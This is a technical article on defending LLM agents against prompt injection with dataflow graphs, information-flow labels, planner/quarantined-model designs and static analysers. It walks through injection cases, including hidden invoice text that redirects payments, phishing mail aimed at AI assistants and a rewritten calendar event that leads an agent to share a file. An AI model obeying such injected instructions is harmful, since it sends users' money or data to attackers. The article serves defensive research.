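# Explicit Dataflow Graphs for LLM Agents: Limiting How Untrusted Text Reaches Privileged Tool Calls

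## How untrusted text reaches tool calls, and what a dataflow graph changes

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses or fills in calls to external tools, such as functions that search the web, read a mailbox or move money. These tools can return untrusted text, meaning text that someone other than the user or developer could have written. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in text that the model should only read, and the model follows them. This can do serious damage when the agent can also make privileged tool calls, which an attacker would want to control because they pay, send or delete something.

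One proposed remedy, which borrows from 1970s computer architecture, is to build the agent as a dataflow graph, a program made of steps (nodes) joined by declared connections (edges) that carry data between them. Unlike in most agents today, each step receives only the data that arrives along its edges. If steps receive nothing else, anyone with the graph can list the routes from a stranger's email to a payment, and the developer can close some of them.

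### The agent loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual agent design as a loop. The program sends the model a list of the available tools and the conversation so far. The model returns either a reply for the user or a request for a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments. If the model requests a call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and calls the model again, until the model returns a final reply. Each message in the conversation has a role (system for the developer's instructions, then user, assistant and tool), but the program flattens all the messages into a single string before every model call.

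Let the initial conversation h₀ be the developer's instructions plus the user's request, and let T be the list of tools. At turn t, the model M produces an action aₜ = M(hₜ, T), the tool returns a result rₜ, and the next conversation hₜ₊₁ is hₜ with aₜ and rₜ appended. So every action depends on every earlier tool result, and the loop has no way to restrict a result to only one argument of one later call.

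Production systems work this way too. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on a user's own machine. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, and OpenAI's engineers take care to preserve this prefix so that the server can reuse its earlier computation. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it replies, and when the user writes again, the new request includes the earlier messages and tool calls. Once the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, including an encrypted item that preserves the model's understanding of what went before. A sentence from a web page can therefore disappear from the visible conversation and still affect the next call.

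### What an injected instruction can choose

The model writes a tool's name and arguments the same way it writes prose. If an instruction in untrusted text influences that output, it can lead the model to call any available tool with any arguments the tool accepts. Because the text stays in the conversation, this can happen again ten turns later.

Prompt injection resembles an older attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers fixed that with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets a submitted value as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that no equivalent exists for language models. A model makes no internal distinction between data and instructions; it only predicts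 the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by training models to give priority to real instructions, marking off the data or running detectors over it, but none of these methods creates a boundary between data and instructions. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf, and calls it inherently confusable. He advises developers to assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the tools.

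Message roles do not supply the missing boundary either. Bolin describes them as a ranking of how much weight the model should give to each piece of content, which influences the model's behavior but does not guarantee it. A call can be reliably blocked only after the model requests it. Costa and colleagues note that the application then decides whether to execute the call, but the basic loop does so without checking.

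Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection in 2022, gives much the same diagnosis. His *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack, GitHub Copilot Chat and Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which researchers had demonstrated attacks that steal data. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, but usually by blocking the route the stolen data took out, so the model remained just as likely to follow injected instructions. He is also scornful of filters that advertise a 95% detection rate. An attacker can keep rephrasing an instruction and trying again.

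Better models have not solved the problem. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four research teams that broke AI agents within ten days, by routes ranging from Anthropic's Claude for Chrome to poisoned memory, and attributed all four attacks to the same flaw. Criminals are also trying to exploit it. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, Mascellino (2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text designed to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, Mascellino (2026) reported in October that another company, Barracuda, had found phishing emails aimed at both human readers and AI assistants.

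*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the case closest to the example used below. On October 22, 2026, the email security company Sublime Security observed a run of fake invoices for around $88,000, mostly addressed to financial controllers. To a human they looked like ordinary fraud, with an impersonated supplier, an invented reply chain and a 10% discount about to expire. The emails also contained an instruction for any agent that might read them, written in special Unicode characters inside white, one-pixel text with no height or width.

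### Dataflow programming

The idea of a program as a graph of declared connections owes much to Jack Dennis and his group at MIT, who wanted computers to do many things at once and were not thinking about attackers.

A conventional processor runs instructions in order and keeps its data in one shared memory that any instruction can change. *A Preliminary Architecture for a Basic Data-Flow Processor* (Dennis and Misunas, 1975) proposed dropping both features. In its scheme, a program is a directed graph, and values travel along the arcs as tokens. An operator may run, without a separate start signal, as soon as every input arc holds a token and its output arcs are empty. It then removes the input tokens, computes a result and places it on its output.

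*Advances in Dataflow Programming Languages*, a 2004 survey by Johnston, Hanna and Millar, illustrates the gain in speed with a small example. A program adds X and Y to get A, divides Y by 10 to get B, and multiplies A by B. A conventional machine takes three time units, while a dataflow machine takes two because the addition and the division do not depend on each other and can run at the same time.

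This works only if operators don't interfere with each other in hidden ways. In the pure model, as Johnston and colleagues explain, nodes have no side effects and there is no global data store, so a node affects only its outputs, and the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Dennis (1975), in *First Version of a Data Flow Procedure Language*, built this restriction into a programming language whose procedures always define functional transformations of values. His later paper, *A Parallel Program Execution Model Supporting Modular Software Construction*, asks that a module behave the same wherever a program calls it from, and that its user need to know only its inputs and outputs, not its internals. One of his rules is called "Secure Arguments", but it was meant to prevent one module from changing shared data while another was still using it.

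Dataflow hardware never displaced the conventional processor. Johnston and colleagues attribute this to parallelism that was too fine-grained, and hybrid designs, which run groups of instructions in sequence, performed better. Dataflow graphs remained in use for writing software, notably in visual languages such as LabVIEW, where the main attraction shifted from speed to easier development.

For agent security, the useful property of a dataflow graph is that each step can depend only on what arrives along its edges. A step with no path from the email therefore cannot depend on the email. A language model breaks one of the original promises of dataflow, because it may return different answers to the same input, but the security argument still holds if the model has no other inputs. A model call that starts from a fresh prompt containing only the declared data comes close to meeting that condition.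 Any influence that arrives another way is hidden state and would invalidate the argument.

A dataflow graph makes an agent safer when it splits the conversation across many edges that each carry only a small part of it. Drawing a graph is not enough, because the ordinary agent loop is already a simple dataflow graph, with one model node and one edge that carries the entire conversation back into it. Every path in that graph runs through the same node, so the developer learns nothing new from listing the paths. Dennis treats programs with memory in much the same way, making the history of past inputs an explicit input in the form of a stream.

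### Labels, and two kinds of influence

To specify which edges matter, a developer has to mark where data comes from and what it may affect. Data enters at sources, such as the user's request, a web page or a company database, and the privileged calls are at the other end of the graph. Costa and colleagues treat the user's messages, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions as trusted. They assume an attacker can tamper with what tools fetch from untrusted sources and can observe the effects of some calls.

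An integrity failure occurs when untrusted data shapes a privileged call, and a confidentiality failure occurs when secret data reaches someone who should not have it. An injected email that changes a bank account number causes an integrity failure, while one that gets the agent to forward the mailbox to a stranger causes both. This kind of data theft is easy when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta".

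The standard way to track both comes from Denning's 1976 paper, *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. It gives every piece of data a label, called a security class, and defines a rule for combining labels when data combine. If a program computes f(a₁, …, aₙ), the result's label is the combination of the labels of a₁ to aₙ, whatever f is. A separate relation states which labels may flow into which. With just two labels, trusted and untrusted, anything computed even partly from untrusted data is untrusted. The rule is deliberately conservative, so an untrusted number multiplied by zero yields an untrusted zero. The label records possible sources of influence, whether or not they affected the result.

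Denning was concerned with secrecy, and her leading example was a military system that must keep classified data out of unclassified files. The same method works for integrity, except that combining data can add possible writers instead of removing permitted readers. Costa and colleagues illustrate this with sets of people. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl may read one document, and Ben, Carl and Dora may read another. Only Ben and Carl may read a text made from both. If the same two groups could have written the documents, all four people could have contributed to the combined text.

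Labels are accurate in the ordinary loop but don't help much. Nobody can tell precisely which part of a prompt shaped a model's answer, so Costa and colleagues give the answer the labels of everything in the prompt. After one untrusted email, the whole conversation is labeled untrusted, and so is each later tool call that the model writes from it.

Values that a program copies or computes from others are not the only carriers of influence. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, give a two-line program in which x is either 0 or 1:

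    y := 1
    if x = 0 then y := 0

When the program finishes, y equals x, although no line copies x into y. Even when x is 1 and the second assignment never runs, y reveals x. This is called an implicit flow, in which information passes through control flow, the choice of which steps run. In an explicit flow, the program passes the value along directly through data flow, the movement of values between steps.

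In the MIT designs, Dennis and Misunas already drew control links separately from data links. A node they called a decider tests a condition and emits a true or false token, which determines whether a gate passes or absorbs a data token. An agent's graph also needs control edges. Without them, it would show every value that goes into a payment but not the test that determines whether the payment happens.

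### The invoice assistant

Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay Acme's invoice and email a confirmation. The invoice is somewhere in the user's mailbox, which anyone can send messages to. The user's company also keeps a register of its suppliers, which outsiders cannot edit. The assistant's dataflow graph has seven steps.

| Step | Declared inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| User request | none | the task and the name "Acme" |
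| Mailbox read | the name | text of the invoice email |
| Extraction model | text of the email | amount and due date |
| Supplier register | the name | Acme's bank account and email address |
| Branch | due date, today's date | due or not due |
| pay(account, amount) | account from the register, amount from the model, result of the branch | the payment |
| send(recipient, body) | address from the register, a fixed sentence containing the amount, result of the branch | the confirmation |

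If the invoice is not yet due, the assistant stops without paying or sending anything. The extraction model has no tools and can return only the two values.

Suppose the email contains a hidden line that says Acme has changed banks and gives a new account number. In the ordinary loop, the model that reads this line also writes the payment call, and it may well use the new number. It may also follow an instruction to send the last fifty emails to an outside address, or to use any other tool it has. In the graph, the line reaches only the extraction model. Even if it completely misleads that model, the account number still comes from the register, where the assistant looked it up using a name in the user's request.

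The amount and the due date do come from the email, though, so an attacker can exploit them without injecting any instructions. The attacker can send a forged invoice with a false total, and the extraction model will return that total even if it works correctly.

So for any agent, we should ask which calls, arguments and branches untrusted text can influence, and by how much. We can test this for a given argument by holding the user's request, the register and today's date fixed, replacing the email with every text an attacker might write, and collecting the values the argument takes. Because the model's answers vary from run to run, we have to include every value the argument could take for each text. If there is only one value, untrusted text has no influence on the argument. If there are k values, the attacker controls at most log₂ k bits of it.

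In the ordinary loop, the account can be any string the payment tool accepts, and the possible calls are limited only by the available tools. In the graph, the account and the recipient each have one possible value, the branch has two, and the amount has as many as the number format permits. These counts don't measure financial harm, since the branch's single bit determines whether the money leaves the account today.

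## Drawing the graph and tracing every path to a privileged call

The invoice assistant has only seven steps, so a careful reader can see from its table that the email never reaches the account number. Larger agents need a procedure, preferably one that a program can rerun after every code change.

### The procedure

1. List the sources, and ask who could have written what each one returns. A source is untrusted if outsiders can write to any part of it, however honest the rest may be. For the assistant, that means the mailbox but not the supplier register.
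2. List the privileged calls and write out their arguments one by one. The assistant has two calls with four arguments: the account and the amount for pay, the recipient and the body for send.
3. Name every input and output of every step.
4. Draw a data edge wherever an output supplies an input, and a control edge from each branch to the steps it switches on or off.
5. Start from the untrusted sources, follow the edges, and record everything they lead to.

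The names matter because a privileged call usually mixes safe and unsafe arguments. If a developer draws one arrow from "extraction" to "pay", the search can show only that the email reaches the payment, not which arguments it reaches. Steps that do too much cause the same problem. If a single model call reads both the email and the register and returns the account and the amount together, both outputs have to count as reachable from the email.

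To make the search exact, let R be the smallest set that contains the outputs of all untrusted sources and obeys three rules:

- If a data edge runs from u to v and u is in R, then v is in R.
- If any input of a step is in R, then all of that step's outputs are in R.
- If any input of a branch is in R, then so are the outputs of every step the branch controls.

An argument is reachable if it is in R. Untrusted text can also determine whether a call happens if a branch that controls the call has an input in R. The rule about a step's outputs is Denning's rule for combining labels, applied to the graph before anything runs. A developer may relax this rule for ordinary code after checking that a given output does not depend on a given input, but may not relax it for a model call.

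*Agentproof* (2026) treats agents as graphs of model calls, tool calls, routers and human approval gates. It notes that standard graph searches can check whether a step is reachable, or whether a gate always comes before a sensitive tool, in time proportional to the number of nodes plus edges. Listing every path can take much longer, because each fork that later rejoins can double the number of paths. It therefore makes sense to find the reachable arguments first and then list the paths into the ones that matter.

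### Four paths from the email

The assistant's graph has nine data edges, including one that carries today's date from the clock. It also has two control edges, both from the branch, one to pay and the other to send.

Starting from the text of the email, the search finds four paths, with → for a data edge and ⇒ for a control edge:

    email text → extraction → amount → pay(amount)
    email text → extraction → amount → send(body)
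    email text → extraction → due date → branch ⇒ pay
    email text → extraction → due date → branch ⇒ send

An auditor can also trace a single argument backwards. From the account in `pay`, the edges lead to the register, then to the name "Acme", and end at the user's request.

In the ordinary loop, the same search would find everything reachable, including the arguments of tools that have nothing to do with invoices.

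A small change can undo much of the graph's benefit. Suppose users get tired of naming the supplier and want to write "pay the invoice that came this morning". The developer adds a third output to the extraction model, the supplier's name, and connects it to the register in place of the name from the request. The register is as trustworthy as it was before, but there is now a fifth path:

    email text → extraction → name → register → account → pay(account)

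A sixth path reaches the recipient of the confirmation, because the address comes from the same record.

| What untrusted text can reach | Ordinary loop | Graph, name from the user | Graph, name from the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| account in pay | yes | no | yes |
| amount in pay | yes | yes | yes |
| recipient in send | yes | no | yes |
| body in send | yes | yes | yes |
| whether the calls happen | yes | yes, through the due date | yes, through the due date |
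| which tools the agent can call | yes | no | no |

The attacker can still send the money only to an account in the register. If the company has 500 suppliers, choosing one conveys about nine bits of information. That could be enough for a dishonest supplier, who could forge an Acme invoice with its own name in the hidden text and collect Acme's money. The confirmation would also go to the dishonest supplier.

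A register lookup depends on its key as well as the register's contents, so whoever chooses the key chooses which record is returned. The path through the key is easy to miss if the register is drawn as a source with no inputs, which is tempting because outsiders can't edit it.

### Shared state in current frameworks

All of this assumes that data travels only along the edges drawn in the graph. Several popular frameworks let developers build agents as graphs, but none of the three below guarantees this.

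Agent Spec, Oracle's format for describing an agent once and running it on several frameworks, comes closest. *Open Agent Specification (Agent Spec)* (Amini, Benajiba et al., 2025) requires components to declare their inputs and outputs, and a data edge connects a named output to a named input. Control edges are a separate type, because branches and loops are hard to express through data flow alone. A developer could describe the invoice assistant in this format with almost no changes.

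However, each flow also has a conversation that the runtime passes implicitly to every component, and any node may append messages to it. If the mailbox step put the email there, any later model step that read the conversation would receive input from the email that no data edge shows. This doesn't affect the assistant's pay and send calls as long as they are plain tool calls that take their arguments from data edges, but it could if a developer later let a model control either one.

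Data edges are also optional in Agent Spec. Without them, a flow keeps a shared set of variables, and each step reads and writes those whose names match its inputs and outputs. Amini and colleagues note that a developer can always convert such a flow to explicit edges by connecting outputs to inputs of the same name and following the control flow to account for overwrites. Even with explicit edges, two nodes may feed the same input, which then takes the value from whichever node ran most recently. If the register and the extraction model both had edges into the account, the account would be reachable even if the register normally ran last.

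In LangGraph, a library from LangChain, edges only decide which node runs next, according to LangChain's *Graph API* documentation. Nodes share data through a state made of named slots called channels, most of which keep only the last value written. A LangGraph diagram is therefore mostly a control graph. For the invoice assistant, it might show the mailbox, extraction, register, branch and payment in a row. An auditor would learn the order of the steps but not whether the account came from the register or the email.

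The declared schemas don't settle the question either, because a node may write to any channel, including those outside its declared input schema. The extraction node could therefore overwrite the account without changing the diagram. The functions that choose the next node also read the shared state. LangChain also supplies a ready-made state with a single channel for the message history, which puts the ordinary loop's conversation back inside the graph. The construct nearest to a data edge is Send, which starts a node with its own input instead of the shared state, but it is meant for running one node over many items in parallel.

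Microsoft's Agent Framework lets steps pass data through messages sent along edges or through shared state. In an example from its documentation, one step reads a file, stores the contents in the shared state and sends only a random ID to the next step, which uses the ID to fetch the contents. Someone who inspected only the messages would see a harmless ID and miss that the whole file, including any instructions hidden in it, reached the next step through the shared state.

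The remedy in all three frameworks is to draw each channel, shared variable or conversation as its own node, with a data edge from every step that can write to it and another to every step that can read it. The search then works as before, though it may report many more paths. If every step reads and writes one channel containing the full message history, the results will be as bad as for the ordinary loop. A developer can shorten the list of paths by giving each sensitive value its own channel that only one step can write to. Memory, retries and other connections that don't appear in any drawing need separate treatment.

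### Extracting the graph from existing code

Most agents are written in code before anyone draws their graph. A program can recover the graph from the code, but conventional analysers miss many of the relevant edges. An agent's tools may appear only as a list in the line that creates the agent, and no function in the program visibly calls them because the framework connects them later.

In July, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) presented *AgentFlow*, an analyser that interprets such lines. It recognises 143 constructs in five frameworks, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK, and identifies the object each name refers to. It then builds a graph with separate edges for components (an agent has a tool), control (an agent may call a tool or hand over to another agent) and data. Shared state gets its own node, with an edge from the agent that writes to it and an edge to the agent that reads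 it. Because no analyser can predict which calls a model will make, AgentFlow includes every call the program permits. On 60 sample projects it recovered 1,222 data edges, while two earlier tools recovered none.

AgentFlow reports a risk when a prompt can influence an agent that can call a sensitive tool, and the agent's output can enter the tool's arguments. It flagged 238 of 5,399 Python projects from GitHub (4.4%), with 4,357 findings. Wang and colleagues checked 100 of the reports by hand and confirmed 73. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, the path was real but the tool was less dangerous than AgentFlow had rated it, for example because it could only read a database. They also checked 100 agents with privileged tools but no report and found nine missed risks, mostly due to custom wrappers and tools that the program attaches while running.

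AgentFlow's search starts from any prompt or instruction, whoever wrote it, rather than specifically from text that a mailbox or web page returns, so the 238 projects are not a count of agents open to prompt injection. AgentFlow also treats a tool's arguments as a group. On the invoice assistant, it could not separate the account from the amount, which is most of what the developer wants to know.

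TaintAWI, an earlier analyser from much the same team, has a better definition of an untrusted source. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, May 2026) examines GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs when something happens in a code repository, such as a stranger reporting a problem (an "issue"). TaintAWI starts from the fields that outsiders can fill in, such as the title and body of an issue, and follows separate data and control edges. It reports paths where the text enters the prompt of an agent that has tools, and paths where the text enters a model's prompt and the model's answer then goes to a script that changes something.

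OpenAI's Codex repository had both. A workflow there pasted each new issue into a prompt that asked Codex to choose labels, and a second job applied the labels with a shell command. The Codex action has a setting that limits who can trigger the agent, but the workflow set it to allow everyone.

TaintAWI analysed 13,392 workflows in about 12 minutes and found a path from untrusted text in 881 of them. In 362, an effective check on who could trigger the agent blocked the path. TaintAWI reported the other 519, and after manual review the team judged 496 of them exploitable. Of those 496, 343 were previously unknown, and in 419 the path ran through a model's answer into a later script. When Wang and colleagues switched off the assumption that a model's answer is untrusted whenever its prompt is, TaintAWI found only 103 of the 496 cases. The best of four other scanners found 78.

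"Exploitable" means that a stranger can influence an operation that runs with the workflow's permissions. The harm could range from a wrong label to a shell command of the attacker's choosing. TaintAWI's precision of 95.6% is well above AgentFlow's 73%, probably in part because GitHub workflows are configuration files that name the inputs and outputs of their steps, so TaintAWI has less to reconstruct. In a sample of 400 reports that came only from the other scanners, TaintAWI had missed 13 real cases.

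They suggest putting only the issue's number into the prompt and letting the agent fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps a stranger's words out of the maintainer's instructions, but it deserves some caution because the agent still reads those words in the result of a tool call. The path still exists, and a search that starts from the issue's fields may no longer find it. The file ID in Microsoft's example hides a path in much the same way.

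### What the wiring alone leaves out

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, released an analyser called APSIS in November. APSIS looks for workflow bugs, which are mistakes in how a developer connected the steps, rather than prompt injection. One such bug, an endless loop, ran up a bill of $47,000 in a real incident.

APSIS gives some idea of how much a bare diagram leaves out. Chen and colleagues collected 861 reports from 13 frameworks and classified 783 of them as workflow bugs. Only about a quarter of these were visible in the topology, meaning which nodes connect to which. The rest depended on how the steps behave, such as what happens when two of them write to the same channel at once. APSIS adds this information to the graph. It was tested on 135 buggy workflows, all of which had passed the frameworks' own checks, and on their corrected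 versions. Of its warnings, 91% were right (precision), and it found 84% of the bugs (recall). With structural patterns alone, recall fell to 50%.

Asking a language model to review the workflow was not a good substitute. The three models tested found between 77% and 88% of the bugs, but also flagged roughly half to two-thirds of the corrected versions.

The share for injection paths may be quite different from a quarter, since wiring mistakes are a different kind of problem, but shared channels cause trouble in both cases. APSIS records edges separately from which steps read and write each channel, so a search for untrusted text that followed only the edges would miss every path through a channel. If the register and the extraction model both write to the account channel at the same time, the diagram shows two writers, and the channel's merge rule determines which account goes into the payment.

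### Possible paths and working attacks

An extracted edge means only that data may flow. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) illustrates this with three tools that contain the same operation for running a command on the computer. One passes along whatever the agent supplies, another replaces the agent's input with a constant, and the third checks the input against a list of allowed commands. A scanner that searches only for the dangerous operation can't distinguish them.

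Cui's analyser, AgentSecGraph, found 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 agent repositories. It recovered a possible dependency on some source for 41% of them and a possible safeguard for 13%. It will have missed some dependencies, because it traces values mainly within local code and lacks complete control-flow analysis for JavaScript and TypeScript, so the 59% without a recovered dependency are not necessarily safe. A recovered dependency also doesn't establish that an operation is dangerous. In a separate set of 22 behaviors that Cui backed with reproduction evidence, only one was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and the other 20 had safeguards and did not qualify.

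Running the agent can settle some of these cases. *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026), presented in November, first builds a graph from the agent's code, annotated with known weaknesses and the agent's own defenses. It lists paths from the agent's entry points to critical operations, writes an attack for each path, and embeds the attack in a realistic conversation of several turns. It then runs the agent to check whether the violation happens. On five open-source agents, including Aider and Cline, it produced an average of 14 paths per agent and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities in all, an average of 8.8 per agent. On the paths that failed, a defense may have blocked the attack, or the model may never have chosen the tool.

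For a developer who wants a guarantee, a successful attack proves more than a failed one. If an attack failed only because of the model's choice of tool, another wording might succeed, so the path belongs on the list. A missing edge in the graph is also worse than a false one, because it can hide the one path an attacker needs, while a false edge only takes an auditor some time to check. An extracted graph is therefore useful for finding problems in an existing agent, but it is weak evidence that none remain. Writing the graph first and having the runtime give each step only the inputs the graph declares provides stronger protection. If the developer forgets an edge, the step fails for lack of data, and somebody will notice.

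## Fixing the calls before any untrusted text is read

The invoice assistant's developer drew its graph by hand for one kind of request. A general assistant gets requests that nobody foresaw, so a model has to write the graph, or at least the list of calls, for each request. If the model does this before it reads any email or web page, their text can't influence which calls it writes.

### Plan, then execute

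This design is known as plan-then-execute. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) illustrates it with an assistant that can use the user's inbox and calendar. The user asks it to send today's schedule to his boss, John Doe. The model writes a plan with one call that reads today's calendar and another that sends an email to John Doe's address, with the body left blank. The program runs the calls only after the plan is written. An outsider who has hidden an instruction in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient. But the body of the email comes from the calendar, so the outsider can put any text in it.

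Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, call the two parts of such an agent the planner and the executor. The executor may be plain code, a small model or a full agent loop that works on one step at a time. An agent loop can bring the original problem back, because it reads untrusted text and chooses calls within its step. Del Rosario and colleagues therefore advise giving the executor only the tool that the current step needs. If the plan is to add up some costs and then email the total, the executor should not be able to send email while it is adding.

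A fixed plan also can't adapt when a call fails or returns something unexpected, so a simple executor either carries on or stops. Del Rosario and colleagues suggest letting the planner assess the failure and write a new plan. This helps with reliability, but if the planner reads the failed call's output to find out what went wrong, an attacker who can make a call fail can put text in front of the planner. A safer version would give the planner only the step that failed and an error code from a short fixed list.

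A fixed plan is rigid, but someone can inspect it before it runs. Del Rosario and colleagues mention the ACE framework, which checks each plan against rules about permitted information flows before executing it. The search for paths from untrusted sources to privileged calls works as well on a plan that a model has just written as on a graph that a developer drew in advance.

### The planner and the quarantined model

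Most plans use the result of one call in another, and the planner has to arrange this without seeing the result. Costa and colleagues pass results by name. When a tool returns a value, the program stores it in memory under a new variable name and adds only the name to the planner's conversation. The planner can write the name as an argument of a later call, and the program swaps in the value just before the tool runs. The program can also restrict the planner's output so that it uses only names that exist.

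Their first example is a request to read the top three emails and send them to a user as a Slack message:

    read_emails(number=3)
    send_message(to=user, message=#read_emails_0)

The planner never receives the emails. The name `#read_emails_0` represents a data edge from the output of the first call to one argument of the second.

That is enough for copying text but not for summarising it, since something has to read the emails. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a division of labor for this. He wanted an assistant that could add the action items from Julia's latest email to his to-do list, without obeying an email that told it to delete his mail. As Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the design, it has three parts:

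- The planner (Willison's "privileged" model) takes the user's request and decides which tools to call, but does not read untrusted text.
- The quarantined model reads untrusted text. It has no tools and can only return an answer.
- Ordinary code, called the orchestrator, runs the tools, calls the quarantined model when the planner asks for it, and swaps names for values.

If the user wants a summary of the three emails, the planner adds a call to the quarantined model between the read and send calls, and passes the summary to the send call by name.

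The quarantined model is still as easy to fool as any other. Costa and colleagues point out that an email could instruct it to return an empty summary. The consequences depend on where its answer goes. In one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples, the quarantined model finds an email address in untrusted text, and the planner refers to that address by a variable name when it sets the recipient of an email. No injected instruction reaches the planner, but whoever wrote the text chooses who gets the email. The invoice assistant has the same problem when it takes the account number from the invoice. Keeping untrusted text away from the planner protects the choice of calls but not the arguments taken from that text.

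### CaMeL: the plan as a program

If the planner writes a program instead of a list of calls, the plan can include conditions such as "if the invoice is due, pay it". Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this pattern code-then-execute. Its best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) describe CaMeL as a refinement of Willison's pattern in which the planner generates code and an interpreter runs it. The code can call both tools and a quarantined model.

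For the request to pay Acme's invoice and confirm by email, a planner might write:

    mail = read_mailbox("Acme")
    amount, due = quarantined("Find the amount and due date", mail)
    supplier = register("Acme")
    if due <= today():
        pay(supplier.account, amount)
        send(supplier.address, "We have paid " + amount)

This is the assistant's graph again. Each use of a variable is a data edge, and the `if` creates the control edges to the last two calls.

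But the planner could instead write a program that gets both the account number and the amount from the quarantined model, which is a reasonable way to pay an invoice. An attacker couldn't add calls to that program, but could redirect the payment by putting a different account number in the email. Because a plan can be unsafe even though its calls are fixed, CaMeL's interpreter also tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before sensitive calls.

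Because the planner may write almost any program, the security argument has to cover almost any program, and Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL has no theorem showing this. CaMeL's developers named formalisation as important further work. Garby and colleagues also found two ways to leak secrets past CaMeL's tracking, one through a branch that the program does not take and the other through the retry loop around the interpreter. FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, has a security theorem, but only for one particular agent loop. Garby and colleagues designed a small language, LLMbda, and proved a guarantee for every program in it, including programs that generate and run more code.

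### SIEVE: the plan as a graph

*SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) has the planner write the graph itself. Before the agent starts, the planner model receives the user's instruction, the list of tools and a description of what each tool returns. It produces an Intent Graph, in which each node is a tool call with its parameters, and each edge links two nodes under a condition such as "On success" or "On failure".

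The planner's prompt requires every parameter value to come from the user's instruction or an earlier node's output. The planner writes an output as a reference, such as `{{nodes.node_1.output.recipient}}`, and may not mix a reference with free text. Taken literally, this would rule out the invoice assistant's confirmation, which puts the amount inside a fixed sentence, unless a separate tool assembled the sentence. The prompt also forbids guessing an item's position in a list. If a tool returns scheduled transactions and the user wants to change the rent payment, the planner can't know whether the rent comes first or fifth, so it must refer to the whole list.

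The rule gives three kinds of binding:

| Binding | Meaning | Invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Literal(c) | the fixed value c from the user's instruction | the name "Acme" |
| Field(u, k) | field k of node u's output | the account, from the register |
| Output(u) | something in node u's output, not yet known what | the amount, from the text of the email |

Since the rule is part of a prompt, the planner may break it by mistake, but no attacker has had a chance to influence the planner yet.

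SIEVE uses this graph to check the agent's calls, rather than running it as CaMeL runs a program. The agent still works in an ordinary loop, reading everything and proposing its own calls. Ordinary code then compares each proposed call with the graph. A call passes if it matches exactly one node whose predecessors have finished and every parameter equals the value that a Literal or Field binding requires. Any other call goes to a second model, the adjudicator, which judges whether the call is necessary for the user's task. SIEVE combines this judgment with three minor signals to approve the call, block it or ask the user.

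So the graph gives less protection than it appears to. An Output binding never passes automatically, because the code can't determine which part of the output is correct. If the invoice's amount appears only in the text of an email, every payment would go to the adjudicator, even when the account matches the register. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, a version of SIEVE that sent every monitored action to the adjudicator called it 3.6 times per task, and the normal version still called it about twice. The graph alone was enough to settle less than half of the cases. The rest went to the adjudicator, a model that reads evidence an attacker may have written.

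Liang and colleagues examined the 19 of 320 attacks that succeeded in their main test. In each one, the user had told the agent to follow the instructions in an outside document, and the attacker had replaced the document's contents. One user asked the agent to carry out the action item in a calendar event called "Introductory Meeting". The attacker had replaced the event's text with an instruction to share a budget file with an outsider, and the adjudicator approved the action. No check against the user's intention could have caught this, because the user had let the document determine the action.

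### Tasks that fit a fixed plan

Costa and colleagues have a definition that separates requests like this from ones that a fixed plan can handle. A task t consists of the user's request, the available tools and a set D of possible states of the data, such as every mailbox the user might have. For each state d in D, let S(d) be the set of action sequences that solve the task, where an action is a tool call or the final reply. The task is *data-independent* if at least one sequence works for all states:

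    ⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, over all d in D

Otherwise it is *data-dependent*. The definition works as intended only if a variable name counts as the same argument whatever value it holds.

Sending the top three emails to a colleague is data-independent, because it takes the same two tool calls whatever the emails contain. Sending a summary of them is also data-independent if a call to a quarantined model counts as a tool call. Costa and colleagues' example of a data-dependent task is to read the top three emails, check whether any contains a meeting request, and create a calendar event if so. Whether the correct sequence of calls includes creating the event depends on what the emails contain.

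A planner that receives only variable names can't do the second kind of task. The names are the same for every mailbox, so the planner's input is the same, and (if we ignore randomness) so is its plan. If that plan solved the task for every mailbox, one sequence of calls would work for all of them, and the task would be data-independent.

Without its due-date check, the invoice assistant's task is data-independent: read, extract, look up, pay, confirm. The check makes it data-dependent, because an invoice due next month requires no payment. A fixed list of calls can't express this, but a program with an `if` can. FIDES handles such cases differently, by letting the planner see only a yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model. Both methods let untrusted data determine which of several prewritten courses of action the assistant takes.

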